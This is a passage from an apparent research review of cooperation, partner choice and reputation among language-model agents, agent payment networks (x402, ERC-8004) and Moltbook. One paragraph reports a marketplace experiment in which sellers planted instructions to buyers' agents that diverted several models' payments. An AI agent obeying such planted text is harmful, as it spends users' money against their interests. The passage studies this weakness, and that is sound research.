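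Rapid changes in behaviour may be a risk when people can change partners. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that selfish behaviour spread between neighbours when networks changed more easily, but cooperative behaviour did not. An agent with a fixed prompt would not pick up selfishness from its partners in this way, but it also could not learn from being dropped by them.

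Finally, people tend to cooperate from the start. About 65 per cent did so in the first round of the games run by Shirado and colleagues, well above the 37 per cent that cooperators needed to spread in the worked example of active linking. Among software agents, the initial share of cooperators depends on developers and operators, and agents that run the same model may all make the same first choice.

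The experiments therefore apply best to a closed marketplace, such as a company's few dozen approved suppliers, whose owners are known and whose work buyers can check. There, an occasional chance to replace a supplier could be enough to support cooperation, and a moderate switching cost need not undermine it.

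## Experiments with language-model agents

People cooperate more when they keep the same partners or can leave bad ones. Language-model agents may behave differently, because their training affects how they play every game. In most experiments with these agents, a program sends the model a prompt containing a description of the game, the results of earlier rounds, and a request for the next move.

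### The same partner or a new one every round

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models. They used the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, adding 1 to each. They called the two moves blue and yellow so that the models would not recognise the game, and told each model to act as a human with a limited ability to calculate. In one condition, a model faced the same opponent for 100 rounds. In the other, they told it that its opponent would change.

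In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of choices with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. None of the models showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon's stayed above 87 per cent. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

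An agent like Qwen 2.5 does not need lasting neighbours to cooperate, but any defector can exploit it. The defector would earn 4 per round and Qwen 2.5 nothing.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the changing opponent had no memory. In a shuffled group, people who have met defectors may become wary of everyone, and their wariness can spread. An opponent without memory cannot become wary, so the test left out one way that changing partners could reduce cooperation.

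Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed hundreds of agents on the networks from the human experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Of nine open models, they chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its overall cooperation rate was closest to people's. On the grid, it cooperated in 29.1 per cent of choices with fixed neighbours and 23.8 per cent with neighbours reshuffled every round. On the uneven network, it cooperated less with fixed neighbours (31.4 per cent) than with reshuffled ones (36.1 per cent). People had cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed neighbours on both networks. The figures for Llama 4 seem to come from single runs, so chance could explain both of its roughly five-point gaps.

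### Records in place of lasting partners

Newer models defect far more readily than the small ones that Gao and Raffo tested. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play one another in five games and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They counted Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two models, and they prompted every model to maximise its own points.

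Four of the games were social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a shared fund for three players
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the return
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense

The fifth game tested coordination and served as a check. Tewolde and colleagues converted the payoffs from the four dilemmas to a common scale, on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. They then added different arrangements that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

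| Arrangement | Partners | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One meeting | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | Same partner for several rounds | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Record of the partner's own recent moves | New partner every round | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Record that also covers the partner's former partners, and theirs | New partner every round | 0.227 | Not calculated |
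| Mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | One meeting | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract with payments that depend on the moves | One meeting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no arrangement, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated.

When partners repeated the game, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a partnership lasted five rounds on average. The prisoner's dilemma was a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 2, with 1 added to every payoff. If a partner stops cooperating for good after a defection, a player gains nothing by defecting as long as the chance of another round is at least c/b, or one half. The chance in the experiment was well above this, and the score rose to 0.587.

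With records, agents met a new partner in every round, as under complete reshuffling, but could see what that partner had done in the last three rounds. Their scores were at most a little more than half of those under repetition, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation with either kind of record if further rounds are likely enough.

Surprisingly, the fuller record produced the lower score, even though it shows whether a partner defected against a defector or a cooperator. Friedman and Resnick's theory relies on this information to tell a justified refusal from cheating. Longer histories also made the records less effective.

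The agents punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Friedman and Resnick's dues for newcomers require the reverse, because a cheat gains by starting afresh if agents treat strangers better than partners with a good record. The evidence that the agents favoured strangers is weak, however. Partners lacked a history only at the start of a game, so the models may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on.

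In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an account of the project, Tewolde suggests that the agents struggled because they had no way to agree on a norm for reading the histories. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned uncertainty about other players far more often with records than with any other arrangement. Tewolde also warns that the scores apply only to the versions tested, and that another way of presenting reputations could do better.

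### When better-earning models replace others

Operators may switch to whichever model earns the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used the payoffs each model had earned against every other to calculate how the population would change over 1,000 steps. All six models started with equal shares, and at each step, models that earned more than average became more common.

Without any arrangement, selection reduced what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o lost points to the models that defected against it, so its share of the population shrank, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. Selection raised the score from 0.587 to 0.992 with repeated partners, where models that cannot sustain cooperation earn less than those that can. Under repetition, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did worst against the final population, scoring 0.643 and 0.616, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.972.

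Replacing one model with another is the slowest kind of strategy change. The result suggests that it can help cooperation a great deal if partners stay together in the meantime.

Nobody knows whether selection would do the same for agents that change partners every round. Tewolde and colleagues did not calculate it, because their method needs a table of what each model earns against each of the others. With records, an agent's payoff also depends on how its partner fared with third parties, so no such table exists. Their calculation for repeated partners covers only the six models and excludes new agents prompted to exploit them.

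### Enforcement within a single deal

Contracts and mediators did not require lasting partners. To form a contract, each agent proposed payments between the players that would depend on their moves. The agents voted on the proposals and could then accept or reject the winning proposal before playing the game once. A good proposal makes defecting unprofitable immediately. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that saves 1 by defecting loses overall if it must pay its partner 2.

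This was the best result for agents that may never meet again, but the experiment left out the main cost. The software observed every move perfectly and transferred the payments for free, whereas the translation buyer from the earlier sections would still need someone to decide whether a translation was good enough.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o ran both the sellers and the buyers in a simulated market. A seller could advertise high quality and deliver low quality, and the buyer found out only after paying. When the market had only ratings, sellers misrepresented their goods. They did so less when they could also attach a warrant, a deposit the seller forfeits if a buyer proves the advertisement false.

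If buyers always challenge false claims, a seller profits from lying under a warrant only if the deposit is smaller than what it saves by producing poor goods. This is true even if the buyer never returns and the seller changes its name the next day, because the market already holds the deposit. But buyers must find it worthwhile to challenge. In this market, they paid a fixed fee for each challenge and received the deposit if they were right.

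### Agents that form and cut their own links

In the experiments on records, agents could treat a partner badly but not avoid it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system that lets agents choose whom to keep as partners. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, gives it a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to stay linked to it for future games. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents, who may revise their own judgements and cut their links to that partner.

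Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini, that started without links. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or made investments that a trustee could keep for itself. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, on average over five runs:

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
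|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and defectors ended up isolated. These clusters resemble those of network reciprocity, but here agents formed them by choosing partners instead of copying neighbours.

Cooperation collapsed among agents with neither reputation nor gossip, even though they could form links. By contrast, students in a similar position in an experiment by Harrell and colleagues, who could change partners but saw no records, cooperated 92 per cent of the time. The language-model agents may have needed a prompt that explicitly asked them to judge their partners.

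Reputation accounted for most of the increase in cooperation in RepuNet, and gossip added only a few percentage points. One reason may be that about 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. Praise for cooperators does less than a warning to protect others from a defector that moves from partner to partner.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute cooperation to partner choice alone. Some agents began with instructions to value the common good, so there were always cooperators to find. RepuNet also had agents assess their own reputation after each meeting, which may have encouraged them to behave well whether or not partners could leave. Separating this effect from that of partner choice would have required a condition with reputations but fixed links, which Ren and colleagues did not include.

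### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed both partner choice and prosocial instructions in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Their system, ALIGN, includes a donation game in which one agent decides whether to help another. The two never meet again, and each then takes the opposite role with a new partner. The recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Agents read the log of past messages before they decide whether to help.

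Zhu and colleagues first worked out what selfish players could achieve. If everyone knows when the game will end, nobody cooperates, because there is no future to protect in the last round and so none in the round before. If the game has no fixed end but only the two partners see what happened, cooperation also fails. With a public record or truthful gossip, cooperation can survive if

γ ≥ c/b

where γ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. When b = 3 and c = 1, γ has to be at least one third. Even then, everyone defecting remains a possible outcome, so an experiment is needed to show what agents actually do.

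Across eight models, agents cooperated more with ALIGN than when they could not gossip. They gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and could discount false messages by comparing gossip with their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages.

Reasoning models cooperated only when a lasting reputation made it worthwhile. Ordinary chat models often cooperated even when they could expect nothing in return, much like Gao and Raffo's small models.

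Gossip's success in ALIGN seems to conflict with the poor scores for records in CoopEval. The difference may be that ALIGN's messages include a judgment of an act as well as a description of it. This would fit Tewolde's suggestion that CoopEval's agents lacked a shared norm. But the two experiments used different games and measures of success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Eight agents that can rewire

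The experiment in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* comes closest to the human games with changeable links. Eight agents each started with a dollar and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could reconsider one existing or possible link, drawn at random, after seeing the other agent's last move.

The table below shows cooperation when all eight agents ran the same model. The columns are the three starting networks: a ring with some random shortcuts, a network with hubs, and a random network.

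| Model | Ring with shortcuts | Hubs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Cooperative models gained links over time, while Gemma 3 lost them. The choice of model mattered more than the network. The prompt also mattered, with agents cooperating 65 per cent of the time when it was neutral and 93 per cent when it told them to maximise the wealth of society.

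The paper attributes the advantage of random networks to their structure, but these networks also had the fewest links, and in theory having fewer neighbours helps cooperation too. In the runs with mixed models, agents started with an average of 2.5 neighbours on the random network, 3.5 on the network with hubs and 6.25 on the ring.

An agent in a group of eight can have at most seven neighbours, so the agents on the ring were linked to nearly everyone from the start. Rewiring could break up little local structure and offered few new partners. The experiment also had no comparison with fixed links. It therefore shows that these agents reward cooperators with links, but not that rewiring caused them to cooperate.

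### Whether a model's strategy changes at all

The time-scale ratio depends on how often an agent changes strategy, and some language-model agents may never do so as long as the model and the prompt stay the same. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, looked for such changes in five commercial models.

Six players started with 40 units each and played ten rounds, giving nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool in each round. If the total reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p), which is more than 20 when p is below one half. A group that understood these payoffs would therefore contribute nothing at low risk and the full target at high risk.

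Four of the five models gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also gave when the risk was zero and giving only lowered their payoff. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

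The models also responded poorly to their partners. When five scripted partners never gave anything, the target was out of reach and the best response was to give nothing, but every model gave something. Two kept giving even after their contributions could no longer affect the outcome.

These results appear to conflict with CoopEval, where models reacted sharply to a partner's defection. But an agent can change its moves while following a single rule, such as cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. If such a rule counts as one strategy, as it does in the theory of leaving without records, an agent with a fixed prompt that takes a new partner every minute is far into the fast-partner regime.

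Ten rounds are too few to show whether an agent that remembers thousands of deals would slowly change its rule. The bidding agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* adjusted their approach within ten rounds, so whether agents adapt may also depend on the game and the prompt.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six agents, all playing together, selection favoured the model that gave the least. In a population of 30, whose members met in random groups of six, it favoured a model that gave exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

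Suppose five players give 20 each and a sixth gives 18, leaving the pool 2 short of the target, and the probability p that players lose what they kept is 0.9. The five can expect to keep 2 each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth does better than everyone it played with, so they copy it. But players in a group that reached the target keep 20, and in a larger population agents can copy them instead. Wider mixing helps here because giving a fair share is worthwhile when others do the same and the risk is high, whereas giving in a donation game is never worthwhile without some further protection.

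### Cheap search without much searching

Partner choice requires agents to consider more than one partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, tested whether they do. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged businesses' agents, and paid for the offer they chose. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Asking another business took almost no effort.

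Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better deals by doing so. When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. With such agents, easy comparison would mainly force sellers to answer faster, rather than to offer more as in Noë and Hammerstein's theory, and a defector can answer as quickly as anyone else.

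Agents that take the first offer create no assortment, because how quickly a seller makes an offer doesn't indicate whether it is honest. Sellers' own claims are little more reliable. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses advertise invented awards and reviews, or plant instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small open models paid the manipulative businesses more, and planted instructions often diverted all of these models' payments.

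Each customer in this market bought without any history, so the experiment could not show whether agents return to a good seller. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with personas and memories could contact anyone on three social platforms, and the same pairings tended to form when the researchers repeated the simulation. Some pairs may therefore be predictable from the agents' characters, even when no network limits whom they contact. The agents had no goals and played no game, so the study did not test whether such pairs cooperate.

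Agents may also prefer partners unlike themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with a conscientious personality largely passed over conscientious partners and recruited vigilant or open ones. A personality in a prompt is not a strategy, but if cooperative agents chose partners this way, they would not end up together, so they need to judge potential partners by past behavior.

### Models tested and identities kept

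The experiments cover several generations of models:

| Experiment | Models | Choice of partner |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Raffo | Falcon, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Phi and Qwen 2.5, all small | None |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Mainly Llama 4 | None |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B | None |
| Huynh and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B | None |
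| Zhu and colleagues | Eight chat and reasoning models | Can refuse help but not choose |
| *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* | Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3, Phi-3 | One link at a time, picked at random |
| Ren and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o mini | Yes, over many rounds |
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-4o | Buyers choose sellers |
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, small open models | Yes, without any history |

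None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in the table played with partners they could not leave, while the experiments that allowed repeated partner choice used older or smaller models. This matters because cooperation varies so much between models. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas where GPT-5.2 almost always defected, so a market of GPT-4o agents may start with many more cooperators than a market of newer ones. The prompt can matter as much as the model's age, since the recent models tested by Huynh and colleagues gave generously when they were not told to look after themselves.

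No agent in these experiments could drop a bad record and return under a new name. Lei and colleagues asked their sellers about re-entering the market with a new identity, but only in an interview. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses the choice between keeping a reputation and exploiting it for gain, but does so mathematically, without using agents.

Agents isolated defectors in RepuNet and shunned them in ALIGN, and the defectors could not change their names. RepuNet's agents all began as strangers without links and were willing to deal with one another, so a defector that could return as a stranger under a new name might have found new partners just as easily.

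## Observations of deployed software agents

In the experiments, researchers decided which partners an agent could meet and how long a game lasted. Software agents buy services and answer one another's messages on open networks, where nobody sets such limits. Blockchains and public forums record many of these interactions, so researchers can check how easily agents change partners and whether they return to old ones.

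### Finding and paying a stranger

A buyer's agent can find, check and pay a seller it has never met without help from a person. It can read the card that the seller publishes through Agent2Agent. If the seller has registered under ERC-8004, the agent can also look up the seller's number on a public blockchain. ERC-8004 provides registries for identities, customer feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on the main networks when Xiong and colleagues examined them in May 2026.

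Payment often goes through x402, a protocol that works in four steps:

1. The buyer's program requests something from the seller's web address.
2. The seller's server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The buyer's program signs an authorisation to pay, usually in a digital token worth one dollar, and repeats the request.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and usually pays the blockchain's fee.

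A buyer paying through x402 needs no account with the seller. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, and the median payment was one cent. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains that payment cards suit such small purchases badly because a standard online card payment in the United States costs 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent. The blockchain fee for x402 payments averaged 1.7 cents, but it is the same whether or not the buyer has used the seller before.

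Switching sellers therefore costs almost nothing, but there may be few working sellers to switch to. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined the main catalogue of x402 services in June 2026. Its 25,163 listings on Base, one of the blockchain networks that agents use most, led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers sent one test request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a demand for payment. Some of the others may have been down only briefly.

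### Registered agents and their ratings

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations under ERC-8004 on three networks, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. By October the number of registered agents in blockchain-based markets had passed 550,000, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most registrations in the May count did not lead to a usable agent, and most ratings were easy to fake:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
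|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file with at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of moving a rating past 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's abstract describes the service addresses as live, but the main analysis counts every address declared in a file. The share of working agents may therefore be even smaller.

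Ratings are easy to forge because anyone except an agent's owner or operator can review it without having bought anything. Owners can get around the ban on reviewing their own agent by using a new wallet. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and a single review can contain a very large number. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

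Capping reviews at 100 would not help much because most agents have so few reviews. The median agent would still need only one more top rating to pass 90. On Base, where a false review cost 0.27 cents, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times as much.

The standard's designers expect other services to filter the reviews, but these services would have little evidence to use, because at least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each network came without proof of a payment or a link to a task.

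The Sybil figures are less certain than the costs. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets first received money from the same source. Ling and colleagues point out that companies managing wallets for many customers' agents also fund them from one account, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels, which suggests automation.

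A permanent ID number under ERC-8004 doesn't yet give a buyer a reliable record of an agent's past conduct. A buyer that relies on the registry alone is in much the same position as the agents in models where agents can leave their partners and no record follows them.

### Whether paying agents come back

Ramji and colleagues studied repeat dealings among x402 users. In the 90 days to 21 June 2026, 136,646 buyers made 24.4 million payments. Only 3,656 of them, or 2.7 per cent, paid anyone in the following 30 days. Of all pairs of buyer and seller, 51.1 per cent had a single payment between them.

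In the theory of leaving, partnerships between cooperators must last at least four rounds on average if b = 3c. A share of 51.1 per cent would imply an average of only about two payments if every pair had the same chance of ending after each payment, but the real distribution is far more uneven. Buyers made about 179 payments each on average, so a minority of pairs must account for nearly all the repeat payments.

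These figures also miss some ties. A pair that started trading just before the end of the 90 days had little time for a second payment, and a buyer that came back with a new wallet would look like one that had left.

The larger problem is that many of the pairs that do last may not be partnerships at all. Ling and colleagues traced the money behind 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026:

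- 21.2 per cent were wallets paying themselves, or payments in closed loops from which no money left.
- 63.8 per cent were payments between linked addresses, for instance wallets that had received their first money from the same source.
- 15.0 per cent went to a recipient with no detected link to the payer.

In one group of linked addresses, a single source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the source. Ling and colleagues do not claim to know why. The aim may have been to rise in public rankings, which favour services with more payments, and a facilitator's free processing made extra payments almost costless. A company might also use such payments for its internal accounts.

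The most persistent payers were those in closed loops and linked groups:

| Payers | Active on one day only | Median span of activity | Still active after four weeks, of those active for more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-payments and closed loops | 2.1% | 220 days | 94% |
| Other linked groups | 2.1% | 48 days | 80% |
| Customers of catalogued services outside any group | 6.1% | 16 days | 59% |

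Across the whole network, 72.6 per cent of payers were active on one day only.

A search of these records for agents with a few lasting neighbours would mostly find wallets of this kind. On Solana, another blockchain, 95 per cent of payers sent at least nine tenths of their payments to a single recipient, but a single source had first funded 57 per cent of all payers there. If one owner controls both wallets, a payment between them involves no dilemma, because one wallet gains what the other loses.

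The evidence of real customers is stronger for the catalogued services. Payments to these services followed a daily rhythm, as human demand does, whereas the linked groups mostly paid at a steady rate around the clock. The services' customers were active for a median of 16 days, which suggests that some kept buying for weeks, but this does not show how long they stayed with any one seller.

The payment network also has little of the overlap between neighbourhoods that clusters of cooperators need. Ling and colleagues found that pairs of recipients among the 40 busiest shared, on average, 0.36 per cent of their combined customers, and most pairs shared none. They describe the network as a forest of separate stars, each with one recipient at the centre. They note that honest shops with many customers would also produce stars, so the shape alone does not prove that the payments were artificial.

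### How agents pick new sellers

Ramji and colleagues' data suggest that buyers do not choose new sellers at random, although most models of partner choice assume that an agent that leaves a partner draws the next one at random. After the 90 days, 813 buyers paid an established seller that was new to them. For 91 per cent of these buyers, the new seller already had a customer who shared another seller with the buyer. Only about a tenth of all established sellers had such a customer.

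This could mean that buyers with similar needs use similar sellers, or that popular sellers are popular with everyone. Ramji and colleagues ranked the candidate sellers in two ways. Ranking them by total number of customers placed the seller that a buyer actually chose above a random alternative 81 per cent of the time. Ranking them by customers who shared a seller with the buyer did so 88 per cent of the time. Popularity therefore explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

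Ramji and colleagues wanted to turn these links into ratings that Sybil identities cannot cheaply inflate. In their system, a seller's score for a buyer depends on payments by other customers of the sellers that buyer already uses. Fake customers count only after they have spent real money at those sellers.

A cheat would have to spend $8,259 to reach the top of the list for all 813 buyers under the best ranking method tested, or 20 per cent of what the buyers themselves had spent. If the system counted only shared customers, $358 would be enough.

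With this method, an agent's lasting ties to old sellers also help it judge new ones. The method worked best when it counted the separate days on which a buyer had paid a seller, which filters out bursts of payments within a few seconds. It cannot rate sellers for a buyer that has never paid anyone, so newcomers would need another way to start, such as a list of approved sellers.

### What holds ties in place

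Agents change intermediaries less often than they change sellers. One facilitator handled 64 per cent of x402 payments on Base, and one handled 68 per cent on Solana. An agent that changes sellers every minute may therefore keep the same facilitator for months, and the facilitator can affect the behaviour of everyone who uses it by changing its prices or rules.

Platforms also control some identities. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 agent registrations and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. A platform that issues identities could limit how many each customer gets.

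An agent that works for a company may have further reasons to stay with a seller. An administrator has to approve each service the agent uses and the data it shares with that service, and a contract may fix the price and assign liability for mistakes. If the company has built other software around the seller's output, someone must test a replacement before the agent switches. These obstacles can take weeks to clear, even though the agent could send its requests to another seller within a second.

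Public payment records do not show such arrangements. They cover the part of the economy where strangers can deal without an account, so they probably make software agents seem to change partners more readily than they do inside companies. We also cannot tell from the records how common each kind of agent is.

### Clusters without partnerships on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents write the posts and comments and people mostly watch. Any agent can reply to any other with almost no effort, so Moltbook shows whether agents that are free to contact anyone settle on particular partners. However, an agent that replies does not give up resources to help another, as it would in a donation, and it loses little if nobody answers.

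*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyses Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 115,031 comments. When one agent had replied to another, the other had also replied to it at some point in about 20 per cent of cases (a reciprocity of 0.197). Of all comments, 93.5 per cent received no reply.

Yet the network looked tightly clustered. Local clustering, the share of possible pairs among an agent's contacts that are also in contact with each other, averaged 0.470, or nearly half.

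An agent can have high local clustering without any replies or repeated interactions. Suppose an agent comments once on a post by each of two popular authors, and one of those authors has commented once on the other's post. The agent's local clustering is 1, the highest possible value, even though the three agents have made only three comments, nobody has answered any of them, and each pair has interacted only once.

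This kind of clustering doesn't account for who replied to whom, how often, or when. Three agents linked only by single comments therefore count as a triangle, even though they lack the repeated interaction and copying that protect cooperators in the network models.

The average also gives an agent with two contacts as much weight as one with hundreds. Holtz's measure for the whole network, which gives busy accounts more weight, was only 0.043. Much of Moltbook consisted of a few busy accounts connected to many others that were rarely connected to each other.

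Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, compared the network on 2 February with random networks in which every agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network was more clustered, so the busy accounts alone do not explain the clusters. However, groups of three agents that included mutual replies were rarer than in the random networks.

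If agents had been forming partnerships, reciprocity should have risen over time, because they would have had more chances to reply. Two studies with longer windows found lower values. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, covered 12 days, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, covered 40:

| Days covered | Comments included | Links with a reply in return |
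|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |
| 12 | Comments on posts only, at most 100 per post | About 1% |
| 40 | All comments on posts, but only some replies to comments | 3.3% |

The three figures are not fully comparable. Authors often answer a commenter by replying to the comment, so leaving out such replies lowers measured reciprocity. This omission probably explains why the 12-day figure is the lowest, and may explain part of the gap between the first and last rows.

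Other measurements don't have this problem, and they also suggest that few ties lasted, because many agents soon went silent. By the end of the 40 days, 92.7 per cent of agents that had posted or commented at least five times had been silent for more than two days. In the 12-day data, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was two and a half minutes.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower clustering, 0.109, in a sample of 3,050 posts. This does not show that the early clusters dissolved, because a small sample misses many of the links that would complete a triangle.

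Some pairs of agents did reply to each other repeatedly. In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) studied 4,434 of the livelier discussions from the first 12 days. Repeated exchanges between a post's author and another agent were more likely when commenters explicitly asked the author to respond. The frequency of such requests is uncertain, because the researchers found them in about 16 per cent of the discussions when they used a language model to judge them in context, but in 76 per cent when they searched for keywords.

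### Why these records say little about cause

Moltbook's agents may have failed to form partnerships because nobody instructed them to do so. In the usual setup, an agent's program downloads a list of steps from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files with what agents did. New limits on posting changed behaviour immediately, but advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook added it to the list of steps.

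According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents also had no lasting memory between sessions. An agent that cannot remember a partner has no reason to prefer it. Hou and Ji caution that people wrote the agents' prompts and goals. Observations of Moltbook therefore don't show how agents with a memory and something to gain from repeat dealings would behave.

Payment records don't show whether the seller delivered. If a buyer pays once and never returns, the seller may have cheated it, or the buyer may have needed only one thing. Without knowing who cooperated, researchers cannot measure assortment or test whether buyers leave defectors faster than cooperators.

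Changes in prices could in principle reveal causes. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator on Base began to charge for each payment, and the number of payments fell by about 680,000 a day, the largest lasting fall in the 280 days. But Ling and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fee from that of operators shutting down large groups of wallets within days of the change. Even if they could, the fee would reveal little about the cost of switching, because it applied to old and new partners alike.

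A marketplace could learn more about how the ease of changing partners affects cooperation by charging some randomly chosen agents for each new partner and comparing them with the rest. Researchers came closer to such a test with an older population of programs, whose behaviour they could alter.

### BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a file-sharing system from 2001 in which users download a file in pieces from one another. Uploading a piece uses the sender's connection and benefits someone else, much like cooperating in the donation game. Bram Cohen, who designed the system, described how it rewards uploading in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003):

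- Each program uploads to about four partners at a time, chosen because they have recently been sending it data fastest.
- It reviews this choice every ten seconds, using each partner's average speed over the past 20 seconds.
- Every 30 seconds, it picks another partner to upload to regardless of speed. This gives newcomers a start and may uncover a faster partner.

Cohen called this tit-for-tat, although a program compares its partners and serves the best ones rather than simply returning what it receives. If a user changed programs once a month, a program would review its partners about 260,000 times for each change of strategy. The time-scale ratio would be lower, because a program usually keeps a good partner after a review.

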